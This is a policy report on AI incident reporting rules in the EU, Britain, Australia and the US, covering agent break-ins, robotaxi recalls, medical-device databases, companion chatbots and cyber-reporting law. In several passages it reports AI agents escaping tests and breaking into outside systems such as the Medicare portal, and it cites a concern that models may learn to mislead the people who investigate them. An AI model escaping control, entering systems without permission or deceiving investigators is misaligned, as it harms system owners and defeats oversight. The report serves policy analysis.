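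The other dispute, which matters more for future cases, is whether the reporting rules cover a model that is still being tested. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the event probably falls outside the reporting rules altogether, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, thinks the Act's drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer has put into service.

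Bot Mutiny reports that an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Office would not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission likens such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The Commission also told MLex that it would decide case by case whether a company's internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty".

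The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which helps the Commission, because an agent loose on the internet is plainly in the real world, whatever its developer intended. But Article 55's duties apply only to models on the market, and an escape is not a release in any ordinary sense. The Commission's strongest argument may be that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as Digital SME points out. OpenAI attributes most of the break-in to the unreleased model, but reporting duties applied to the released one.

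A ruling on that narrow ground would not settle a later case that involved only unreleased models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) likewise argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in certified operations. The most demanding tests of AI models take place before release, when the Act's duties are weakest.

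### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and relies on existing regulators and voluntary cooperation. Three kinds of body could receive a report.

The AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests advanced models and studies their risks. It has the expertise to understand an agent's escape, and developers that give it access to their models already have contacts there. But it is a research body and cannot require a report, fine a developer or compensate a victim.

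Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Organizations report cyber incidents to it, and it helps with serious cases and warns others. Reporting to it is mostly voluntary, and it is not a regulator. Operators of essential services are legally required to report incidents to their sector's regulator, normally within 72 hours. Any organization that loses personal data may have to tell the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, within 72 hours. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, provides for a first notice within 24 hours to both the regulator and the Centre. Few other arrangements notify both a security body and a regulator from the start.

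Consumer complaints in Britain go to different bodies. Someone misled by a chatbot would normally contact Citizens Advice, a charity that passes cases to local Trading Standards officers. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies for breaking consumer law but does not resolve individual complaints. The Office for Product Safety and Standards deals with dangerous goods, and Ofcom regulates many online services, including some chatbots. None of them has a general duty to collect reports of AI incidents, so complaints about the same model could reach several of them without anyone connecting the complaints.

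If an American developer's agent broke into a British government website, the developer could report it to the Institute, the Centre or the affected department. No British law clearly requires the developer to tell any of them unless the incident involves personal data or a regulated service.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia was in much the same position when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare statistics portal. Its critical infrastructure law requires operators to report a cyber incident to the Australian Signals Directorate within 12 hours if it significantly disrupts an essential service, and within 72 hours in less severe cases. Its privacy law requires organizations to tell the privacy regulator and the people affected about a data breach likely to cause serious harm. Suppliers of consumer goods must report within two days any death or serious injury linked to their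 products. These duties fall on whoever runs the service, holds the data or sells the product, and none is aimed at a developer whose AI agent breaks into someone else's computer.

The Medicare case shows the weakness of relying on the victim to report, because Services Australia did not know it was a victim until it received OpenAI's email. Once staff confirmed the flaw, the news reached the Signals Directorate the same day, so that part of the security channel worked reasonably fast.

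The best-documented responses since then have been political. Pressure from the government and parliament produced an apology and more information than most victims get. But the taskforce due to propose better reporting rules is OpenAI's own initiative, and its proposals would need legislation to bind Google or Anthropic. A modest rule would address the worst of the delay if it gave developers a day or two, after finding out that their agent had entered an Australian system, to notify the system's owner and the Signals Directorate.

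### What product safety and security rules each miss

The EU starts from product safety, so its rules depend first on what is on the market and what category it belongs to. They give a company a written definition, a deadline, a named recipient and the prospect of a fine. The recipient is a regulator that can act against the product, and a market surveillance authority can also take complaints from the public. This approach makes the law weak on agents that escape during training, near-misses and anything built solely for national security. Article 55 does not require the provider to warn the victim. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another.

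The US federal approach starts from security threats, and its strengths are nearly the opposite of the EU's. The White House demand and the joint guidance on control incidents apply whether or not a model is on sale, and the guidance also covers near-misses, which companies in Europe would probably not report. But neither has the legal force of the EU's rules, and neither gives a clear route for reporting a chatbot that harms its own users. Under EU law, a report of a death caused by such a chatbot could at least reach the AI Office if the chatbot ran on a model with systemic risk.

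The contrast is only partial, since NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act are security laws and the Commission has brought ENISA into its work on the break-ins. But the EU has no rule connecting the two sides. A CSIRT that traces an attack to an AI agent has no general duty under these laws to tell the AI Office, and the AI Office may hold the developer's account of an attack that a CSIRT is still trying to explain.

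## What happens to reports of harm to consumers?

No US agency collects reports of AI incidents as a separate category. A consumer's report goes to whichever agency regulates the product, mostly under rules that predate modern AI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) handles driverless car crashes, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles faulty AI-based medical devices, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles dangerous household products, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles deceptive services.

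| Agency | Who must report | Deadline | What the public sees | What the agency can order or seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | 106 named companies that make or operate automated vehicles | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for some lesser ones | Most of each report, in monthly data files | Recalls and fines |
| FDA | Device manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals | For manufacturers, usually 30 days; 5 days if the danger calls for urgent action | A searchable database without trade secrets | Recalls |
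| CPSC | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers | 24 hours after learning of a serious hazard | Recall notices and consumers' complaints, but seldom companies' own reports | Recalls, refunds and fines |
| FTC | Nobody, in most cases | None | Totals and the cases it brings | Changes in conduct; sometimes refunds or fines |

### Crashes of automated vehicles

NHTSA has the most detailed rules for AI. Since 2021 it has required crash reports for self-driving vehicles and for cars whose driver-assistance systems control steering and speed while a human stays responsible. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag inflates, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving vehicles, the five-day limit also applies if a vehicle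 needs a tow. Companies report less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles, such as those that cause more than $1,000 in damage, monthly.

A complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper article is enough to start the reporting deadline running, even if the company hasn't verified the claim. Under a rule like this, OpenAI could not have spent four weeks investigating the Medicare breach before telling anyone. As a result, the first reports are sometimes wrong, and companies correct them later.

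Until 2025, companies had one day to report the worst crashes, so they had to keep staff on call every weekend. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency extended the limit because its own staff often took several days to follow up, and because most companies contacted it immediately about notable crashes anyway.

NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year and estimates that each takes two hours to prepare. The total includes updates to earlier reports, so the number of separate crashes is smaller. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analyzed 1,493 crashes of self-driving vehicles reported since July 2021.

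The public can read much of this material. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the monthly files name the company and the vehicle model and normally include a description of the crash. Companies may ask the agency to withhold that description, the software version, and whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, so the amount of public information can vary widely between companies under the same order. TechSpot reports that Tesla redacts its reports so heavily that they reveal almost nothing about most accidents, while Waymo, Google's sister company, releases more.

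The files are also a poor basis for ranking companies, because NHTSA doesn't collect the number of miles driven. Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over 270 million miles, but the crash files alone can't confirm or refute that figure. Driver-assistance crashes can also go unreported, because many of these cars send little data to their makers, who may never hear of a crash unless the owner complains. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticizes NHTSA for narrowing the rule in 2025, when it stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow.

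### Waymo's freeway ban and recalls

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that three had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic. The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, and on November 19 it filed two recalls with NHTSA.

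One of Waymo's two recalls concerns driving in closed freeway lanes. The other, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), concerns robotaxis that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The remedy for both is a software update. When Waymo announced the recalls, it had reportedly sent out the update for the second fault but was still developing one for the first.

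By the end of the month, anyone could find out what was wrong with the cars, whether a remedy existed and roughly how many cars were affected. (Rivers gives 4,488, the whole driverless fleet, while The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871.) Because this information was public, people could also see that the problem had come back. Earlier in 2026, Waymo had recalled thousands of robotaxis after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The earlier remedy evidently didn't cover every case.

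The crash-reporting order played little part in this. It defines a crash as a physical impact, and Waymo said the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries. NHTSA has also declined to require reports of near-misses, because they would add to companies' workload. Other safeguards worked instead. The fault occurred on public roads, once in front of the highway patrol, and a state agency had the power to suspend the robotaxis. A separate law requires manufacturers to tell NHTSA about any safety defect, even if there has been no crash. A rule that excluded near-misses would leave many more incidents undetected inside an AI company's test environment, where no outside authority is present to see them.

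### Medical devices: many reports, little information

The FDA's database of medical device problems, known as MAUDE, covers some near-misses. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

Nobody has an authoritative count of the reports that involve AI, and the published counts cover different periods and sets of devices. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of those reports mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. *Benefit-Risk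 Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489, all about 36 devices, or 5% of those studied.

Researchers also have to search by product and company name. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases and found that most don't mark which devices use AI. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices, but says it is not comprehensive.

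The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Reports of problems with it increased after the manufacturer added AI in 2021, but they do not establish whether the AI was responsible. Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change. The agency has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, replies that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

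The increase justifies an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the AI was at fault. The database doesn't record how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi, so heavier use could explain part of the rise. The reports are unconfirmed, and the FDA warns that they cannot establish blame on their own.

Babic and colleagues checked their 943 reports for missing information. They counted a field as missing if it was blank or marked "No information", and compared the results with those for reports on medical devices in general.

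| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The 73% may be too high, since the paper's own counts, 610 of 943, work out to 65%.)

The location matters more for AI than for a hip implant, because an algorithm trained on one hospital's patients may perform badly on another's. The FDA's three categories of event (malfunction, injury and death) do not suit this kind of failure. If a program misses more tumors in one ethnic group than in another, a doctor treating one patient may never notice a malfunction. The categories are also unreliable for more obvious harm. Two of the 943 reports were classified as deaths, but neither description connected the death to the device.

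Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reports. They aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, as Babic and colleagues suggest. If so, companies that report conscientiously will look worse than competitors that don't.

Reports do not always give warning of devices that companies later recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024. A search of MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries found nothing about 22 of the 43, so an outsider who relied on these databases would have had no warning about those devices. However, a search by name can miss reports, and some manufacturers may have discovered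 the fault themselves before it harmed anyone, which would be a success.

Better forms would help only if the FDA had enough people to read them. According to Reuters, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's main unit for such devices left or lost their jobs early in 2025, and some reviewers' workloads have nearly doubled.

### Household products and deceptive services

The CPSC has the shortest deadline of the four agencies, but the law it enforces was written for physical hazards such as fire and choking. In October 2024, Humane recalled the charging case for its AI Pin, a wearable assistant, because the battery could catch fire, a fault unrelated to the AI. It is much less clear that the commission would treat a talking toy's words as a product defect if the toy told a child where to find the kitchen knives. A chatbot on a website may not be a "consumer product" under the law.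 The commission doesn't appear to publish a count of reports about AI, and the law generally keeps companies' own reports confidential unless the case leads to a recall or legal action.

The FTC relies on people who choose to complain. Its database took in about 6.5 million reports in 2024, mainly about fraud, identity theft and poor service. The agency looks for patterns and shares the reports with other law enforcement bodies, but it doesn't resolve individual cases. In one case involving an AI product, the FTC finalized an order in February 2025 against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The company had to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers.

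Very few of the complaints to the FTC concern psychological harm from chatbots. Wired magazine requested every complaint that mentioned ChatGPT and received 200, filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were about ordinary matters such as canceling a subscription, but a handful described delusions or paranoia. By contrast, OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 users a week show signs of risk. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a sign of risk is not an injury and ChatGPT may not be its cause. Still, the gap suggests that the complaints are a very poor guide to how common such problems are, since a person experiencing a delusion is unlikely to report the chatbot that encourages it.

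The FTC can also investigate without waiting for complaints. In the summer of 2026 it opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and its officials confirmed this on September 30, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The allegations concern unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. By mid-October the agency, whose chair also helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026). None of the leading AI developers is known to have sent the FTC an incident report.

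### How harm from companion chatbots became known

Companion chatbots simulate a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Some of the most serious allegations against consumer AI products concern these chatbots. The allegations became public mainly because families sued and journalists covered the cases.

In the best-known example, a family sued Character.AI for wrongful death in 2024, alleging that its chatbots had drawn a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his suicide. After the lawsuit, several states began investigating and identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company later restricted minors' access to some features, but the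 attorneys general worried that the restrictions were incomplete and that a new owner could reverse them.

Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 raised a further problem because its assets included users' private conversations. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing a sale of the chats, which included those of 2.1 million minors. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won the auction, subject to court approval, and said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. That meets part of the objection, but adults' data would still go to the buyer.

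In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave them 45 days to answer. The commissioners' statements suggest where they had learned of the danger. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Melissa Holyoak's concern about "reports" of alarming interactions with young users, and Mark Meador cited Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. The FTC used a power meant for broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the inquiry could not itself lead to a penalty. The agency doesn't appear to have published any findings.

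Lawsuits can win compensation for the family, which none of these reporting systems offers. Jordan Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. However, a lawsuit usually comes after the most serious harm has happened, and it depends on a family that knows about the conversations and is willing to make them public. If the family never looks at the phone or can't face a trial, the harm goes unrecorded.

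Under a rule like NHTSA's, which counts a lawsuit as notice, Character.AI would have had to send a report within days of learning of the 2024 case, and its competitors would have had to do the same for similar allegations. A regulator could then have compared the products long before the FTC sent its questions.

Deciding which deaths to report is difficult. NHTSA avoids arguments about cause by asking only whether the automated system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. An equivalent test for chatbots, such as whether the person had used one in the past month, would cover the deaths of many people who had only asked for help with homework. A workable rule would probably have to depend on what the conversations contained, such as whether the user had discussed suicide with the chatbot. The company would then have to search private chats after a death, which raises privacy problems that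 a crash report does not.

California has taken a more limited approach. Its law on companion chatbots, SB 243, lets injured users sue operators. From July 2027, it also requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. Those totals could reveal a trend but won't include details of individual cases.

### Small deployers, open models and ordinary users

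Character.AI's case also shows that a consumer's injury depends little on the size of the model. A small company can build a companion chatbot on a modest model, and the state laws on frontier AI would not apply to it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo published by the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, makes a broader version of this objection to New York's RAISE Act. It argues that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for AI agents, and proposes judging risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control.

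Matias and Zhang's main examples involve systems that the original developer cannot monitor. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the company that released it usually cannot see what happens next, so it has nothing to report. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026, developers had also released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many for finance and business. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy a model.

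The memo also predicts problems with the reports themselves. There is no accepted standard for describing or analyzing AI incidents, and training may reward models for misleading the people who test or investigate them. The RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, so the memo recommends making reports less burdensome to file and setting strict rules on conflicts of interest.

One argument for thresholds is that they keep the number of reports manageable. NHTSA's experience with car reports offers some evidence. After reviewing thousands of them, the agency concluded that reports of minor "fender benders" were less likely to be useful, and it stopped requiring many of them. That and other changes cut companies' estimated workload from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. AI could produce far more reports than cars do. If operators reported one incident a year for each of 200,000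 agent tools, the total would be about 20 times what NHTSA expects.

But this argument justifies a threshold based on harm, not on computing power. NHTSA's criteria depend on what happened in the crash, so a small robotaxi company named in the order must report a death just as Tesla must. A similar rule for AI could require a report when a small clinic's chatbot gives advice that puts a patient in the hospital, but not when an agent books the wrong flight. It would cover more companies than the frontier laws do and could still produce a modest number of reports.

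Even a harm-based rule would not reach someone who runs an open model at home, or a fraudster, who has good reason to stay silent. NHTSA faces a milder version of this problem with cars that send no data to their makers, and it supplements companies' reports with owners' complaints, police reports and news stories. An AI regulator would need similar sources.

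## What do cyber incident reporting mandates teach?

The split between consumer and security reporting is older than AI incident reporting. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) describes how the Department of Homeland Security sorted US rules on reporting cyber incidents into two groups in 2023. Most federal rules mainly protect national security, the economy, public safety or essential services. The remaining federal rules, and nearly all state ones, protect privacy, consumers or investors. Rules in the first group tend to have shorter deadlines.

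California passed the first state breach notification law in 2002, so researchers and auditors have had time to measure what some of these rules achieve. CIRCIA, the newest and broadest federal mandate, is still unfinished, and its history shows how hard it is to turn a general duty to report into a working rule.

### Who would report under CIRCIA

Congress passed CIRCIA after several large attacks, including one in 2021 that shut the Colonial fuel pipeline for a week. Until then the government had mostly relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), and no agency could see all the attacks on critical infrastructure.

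The 2024 proposal covers organizations in any of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that are too large to count as small businesses in their industry. It also covers some smaller organizations because of what they do, including certain hospitals, communications providers and defense contractors. CISA estimates that the proposal covers 316,244 organizations in total. The sectors include food and agriculture, commercial facilities and information technology, so a large hotel chain could have to report incidents, as could a power company.

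An incident is reportable if it meets any one of four tests, which Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, summarize:

1. **A substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability**, such as the theft of a large customer database.
2. **A serious effect on safety and resilience**, such as an intruder changing the settings at a water plant.
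3. **A significant disruption of operations**, such as ransomware that stops a factory.
4. **A significant compromise through a third party**, such as an intruder who gets in through the organization's cloud provider.

The affected computers do not have to be critical infrastructure themselves, so a serious attack on a power company's payroll system would count. The statute excludes good-faith tests that the system's owner specifically requested. That exception would not have covered the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, because the systems' owners had not requested any tests.

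The organization must report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a qualifying incident has occurred, and CISA may not set a shorter deadline. If it pays a ransom, it must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack would not have qualified. It must send updates whenever it learns something substantially new, until the incident is over. If an organization fails to report, CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena and ask the Attorney General to enforce the subpoena in court.

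### What the government may do with a report

CIRCIA gives companies considerable protection in exchange for their reports. Under the U.S. Code section *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, federal agencies may use a report only for listed purposes. These are mainly cybersecurity, identifying threats and flaws, prosecuting the attackers, and responding to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, or to serious threats to children. General consumer protection isn't on the list, so an agency probably couldn't use a report to investigate whether the company had misled customers about its security, though it could use one to help stop a fraud in progress.

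Several other protections apply:

- No federal, state or local government may regulate or penalize the company using information that it obtained solely from the report.
- The report is exempt from federal and state public records laws.
- Nobody can sue a company for submitting a required report, or use the report as evidence in court.
- CISA must conceal the victim's identity when it passes on what it has learned to other companies or the public.

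These protections are limited. The ban on use in court covers the report and any material the company created solely to prepare it, but not the server logs, emails and other records of the attack. A regulator that learns of the same incident from a customer or a newspaper can still investigate as usual.

The ban on regulatory use does not apply if a regulator expressly lets companies satisfy its own reporting rule by reporting to CISA. A regulator can therefore use CISA's copy of a report for enforcement only if it accepts that report in place of its own form. This gives regulators a reason to accept one common report, although companies might write less freely if they know a regulator will read it.

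### Four and a half years without a rule

CIRCIA became law on March 15, 2022, but it imposes no obligations on companies until CISA issues a final rule. The law gave CISA two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to finalize it. CISA published its proposal on April 4, 2024, received hundreds of comments, and then missed the October 2025 deadline. It also missed a target of May 2026, according to Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. SC Media attributes some of the delay to a shutdown at DHS. CISA held four days of virtual town halls in June 2026, and in July the government set a new target of September.

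CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it was still listed as pending on November 10. Fein and colleagues note that the review can take up to 90 days, or until December 30. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says the draft text is not public, so nobody outside the government knows how far it differs from the proposal.

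By early December there was no public sign of approval. On December 7 the White House told regulators to review their policies and find ways to encourage companies to share threat information voluntarily (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

A similar delay would matter more for AI, because a rule that took nearly five years to write would describe systems that developers had already replaced. Congress left CISA to define who must report and what counts as an incident, and most of the arguments have been about those two definitions. California avoided that wait by writing its definitions into SB 53, but it can't easily lower the law's very high threshold, even though AI agents have now broken into real systems. A law could instead set a simple initial threshold and let an agency revise it.

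### Too many reports, or too few

According to Fein and colleagues, several participants in the June town halls warned that the four tests would flood CISA with reports of little value. CISA expects 210,525 reports over its analysis period, which ends in 2033. If reporting had begun in 2026, that would have averaged about 26,000 a year, or one for every 12 covered organizations. CISA puts the cost at $2.6 billion, of which $1.4 billion would fall on industry. Industry's largest cost is learning what the rule requires, followed by preserving records and then filing the reports, so a shorter form alone would save companies relatively little.

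When critics complained that the tests were too broad, CISA officials repeatedly asked them for exact wording and objective criteria but did not promise to narrow the tests. That was a reasonable reply to such a general complaint. It is less clear that the agency could handle the reports, because it was short of staff in 2025 and 2026. In September it was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

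Mandates can also produce too few reports, as they have in the US electricity industry. The industry's standard requires power companies to report certain cyber incidents to CISA and to the industry's own information-sharing center. The federal energy regulator ordered this broader standard in 2018 because the previous one produced so few reports. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) cites an official count of only 16 reports in the broader standard's first four years, none of which qualified as a "Reportable Cyber Security Incident", the standard's main category.

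Sixteen reports could mean that the power grid is well defended or that companies disclose little. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that works with the industry, suggests that some companies disclose only what the rules require, partly because they worry about where sensitive details will end up. An agency that receives four reports a year can't easily tell which explanation is right, and it can't learn much about patterns. The offices that receive critical safety incident reports under the state AI laws may soon have the same problem.

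### One incident, several deadlines

Duplication is the other main complaint. In 2023, DHS counted 45 federal reporting requirements at 22 agencies, with seven more expected, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex federal report finds* (2023). In July 2026, Congress's audit office, GAO, found 48 regulations that require cyber incident reporting, according to Wiley's *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom*. Another 72-hour reporting requirement, for federal contractors that handle sensitive data, was nearly final in October, according to Starks's *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (2026).

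The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) compares three rules, all from DHS agencies. The table adds two more that financial companies mentioned to GAO.

| Rule | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (not yet final) | About 316,000 organizations | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment |
| Coast Guard | Ships, ports and offshore facilities | National Response Center | "Without delay" |
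| Transportation Security Administration (proposed) | About 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators | CISA | 24 hours |
| National Credit Union Administration | Credit unions | The regulator | 72 hours |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Listed companies | The public | 4 business days after finding the incident material |

A pipeline terminal at a port could fall under the first three rules at once, and each defines a reportable incident differently. The Coast Guard knew about CIRCIA when it wrote its rule but chose its own definition, saying the two kinds of report served different operational purposes.

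The total count exaggerates what any one company faces. GAO attributes 19 cybersecurity regulations to the energy sector, but Ampyx Cyber points out that only two of them require incident reports. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how many facilities would be subject to all three DHS rules. Much of the evidence about the burden comes from the companies that bear it. Some told GAO that compliance with cybersecurity rules takes up to half of their staff's time, but that figure includes plans and audits as well as incident reports. GAO's most recent panel, in July 2026, had only six members. The complaint that duplicate reporting slows the response to an attack is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the delay.

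To avoid duplicate reports, CIRCIA exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it already has to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar time. The exception applies only if CISA and the other agency have signed an agreement to share the reports. CISA's 2024 proposed rule did not name any existing requirements that would qualify, and lawmakers and companies complained that CISA had set the standard so high that few, if any, could meet it.

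At the town halls, CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not offer to relax the standard, according to Fein and colleagues. Companies also objected that they would have to report too much within 72 hours, and CISA replied that they can send what they know and add the rest later. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

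Harmonization is difficult partly because agencies need different information. The Congressional Research Service notes that a failure in a ship's navigation system has little in common with a cyberattack on a financial market. A single definition could be too broad for one sector and too narrow for another. A common form is easier to achieve. Power companies can already use a Department of Energy form to file the report that the electricity standard requires, even though the department's own rules have different thresholds.

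Some companies object to any central collection of reports because a single database of their weaknesses would attract attackers. The Congressional Research Service responds, correctly, that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone reports them. A database could still help attackers find them, though. AI incident reports would carry a similar risk if they included working jailbreaks, which is a reason to leave those details out of the first form and send them separately.

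It would be much easier to agree on a common form for AI incident reports now, while there are still few rules, than after 22 agencies had each designed one. The state laws on frontier AI use similar definitions, and California can accept a federal report in place of its own.

### The SEC's rule and the national security delay

The SEC's rule, adopted in 2023, serves investors. A listed company must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. It must describe the incident and its likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would hamper its response.

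Public disclosure can occasionally help an attacker or expose an investigation, so the rule lets the government postpone it:

1. The company asks for a delay, normally through the FBI, by the time it decides that the incident is material. The FBI tells companies that it will not process late requests. Asking does not stop the four-day clock.
2. The FBI collects the facts, consults other agencies and passes the request to the Department of Justice.
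3. The Attorney General decides whether disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The danger has to come from the disclosure itself. For example, it might reveal a flaw that nobody can fix yet. A very serious attack does not qualify just because it is serious.
4. If the Attorney General agrees and tells the SEC in writing, the company can wait for up to 30 days.
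5. The Attorney General can add another 30 days, and then a final 60 in extraordinary circumstances that involve national security. Anything beyond those 120 days needs an order from the SEC.

The government doesn't appear to publish a count of these delays, but they seem to be rare. At least two companies have disclosed receiving one. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its cellular customers. The Department of Justice approved a delay in May and another in June, and AT&T told the public in July, 84 days after learning of the theft. F5, which makes network equipment, discovered in August 2025 that hackers working for a foreign state had stolen some of its source code and information about unfixed flaws. It received a delay in September and disclosed the theft in October, 67 days after discovering it.

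The benefit of waiting is clearer in F5's case. The company released security fixes on the day it disclosed the theft, and an earlier announcement would have drawn attackers to flaws that its customers could not yet repair. AT&T's delay may have helped the police, since the company said at least one person had been arrested by July, but customers spent those weeks unaware that someone had a record of whom they had called.

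The procedure has features worth copying for AI. An official outside the company decides whether there is a good reason to wait, and the permission expires unless that official renews it. OpenAI, by contrast, decided alone to investigate for at least 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia. An AI version would need to limit the delay to public disclosure, because the owner of a system with an open flaw should hear about it immediately.

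The SEC's rule would rarely reveal a control incident. It defines a cybersecurity incident as one that harms the company's own systems or the information on them. If a listed developer's agent broke into someone else's server, this part of the rule would probably not apply, although the developer might have to tell investors about it for other reasons, such as a large lawsuit.

### Who does what after an attack

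US policy on responding to cyberattacks divides the work by function. A 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, set out three main tasks and gave each to a different part of the government:

- **Asset response** means helping the victim. CISA, which took over this role from an earlier DHS office, finds the flaw, helps restore systems and warns others who may be at risk.
- **Threat response** means pursuing the attacker. The FBI leads this work, which includes collecting evidence, identifying those responsible and disrupting their operations.
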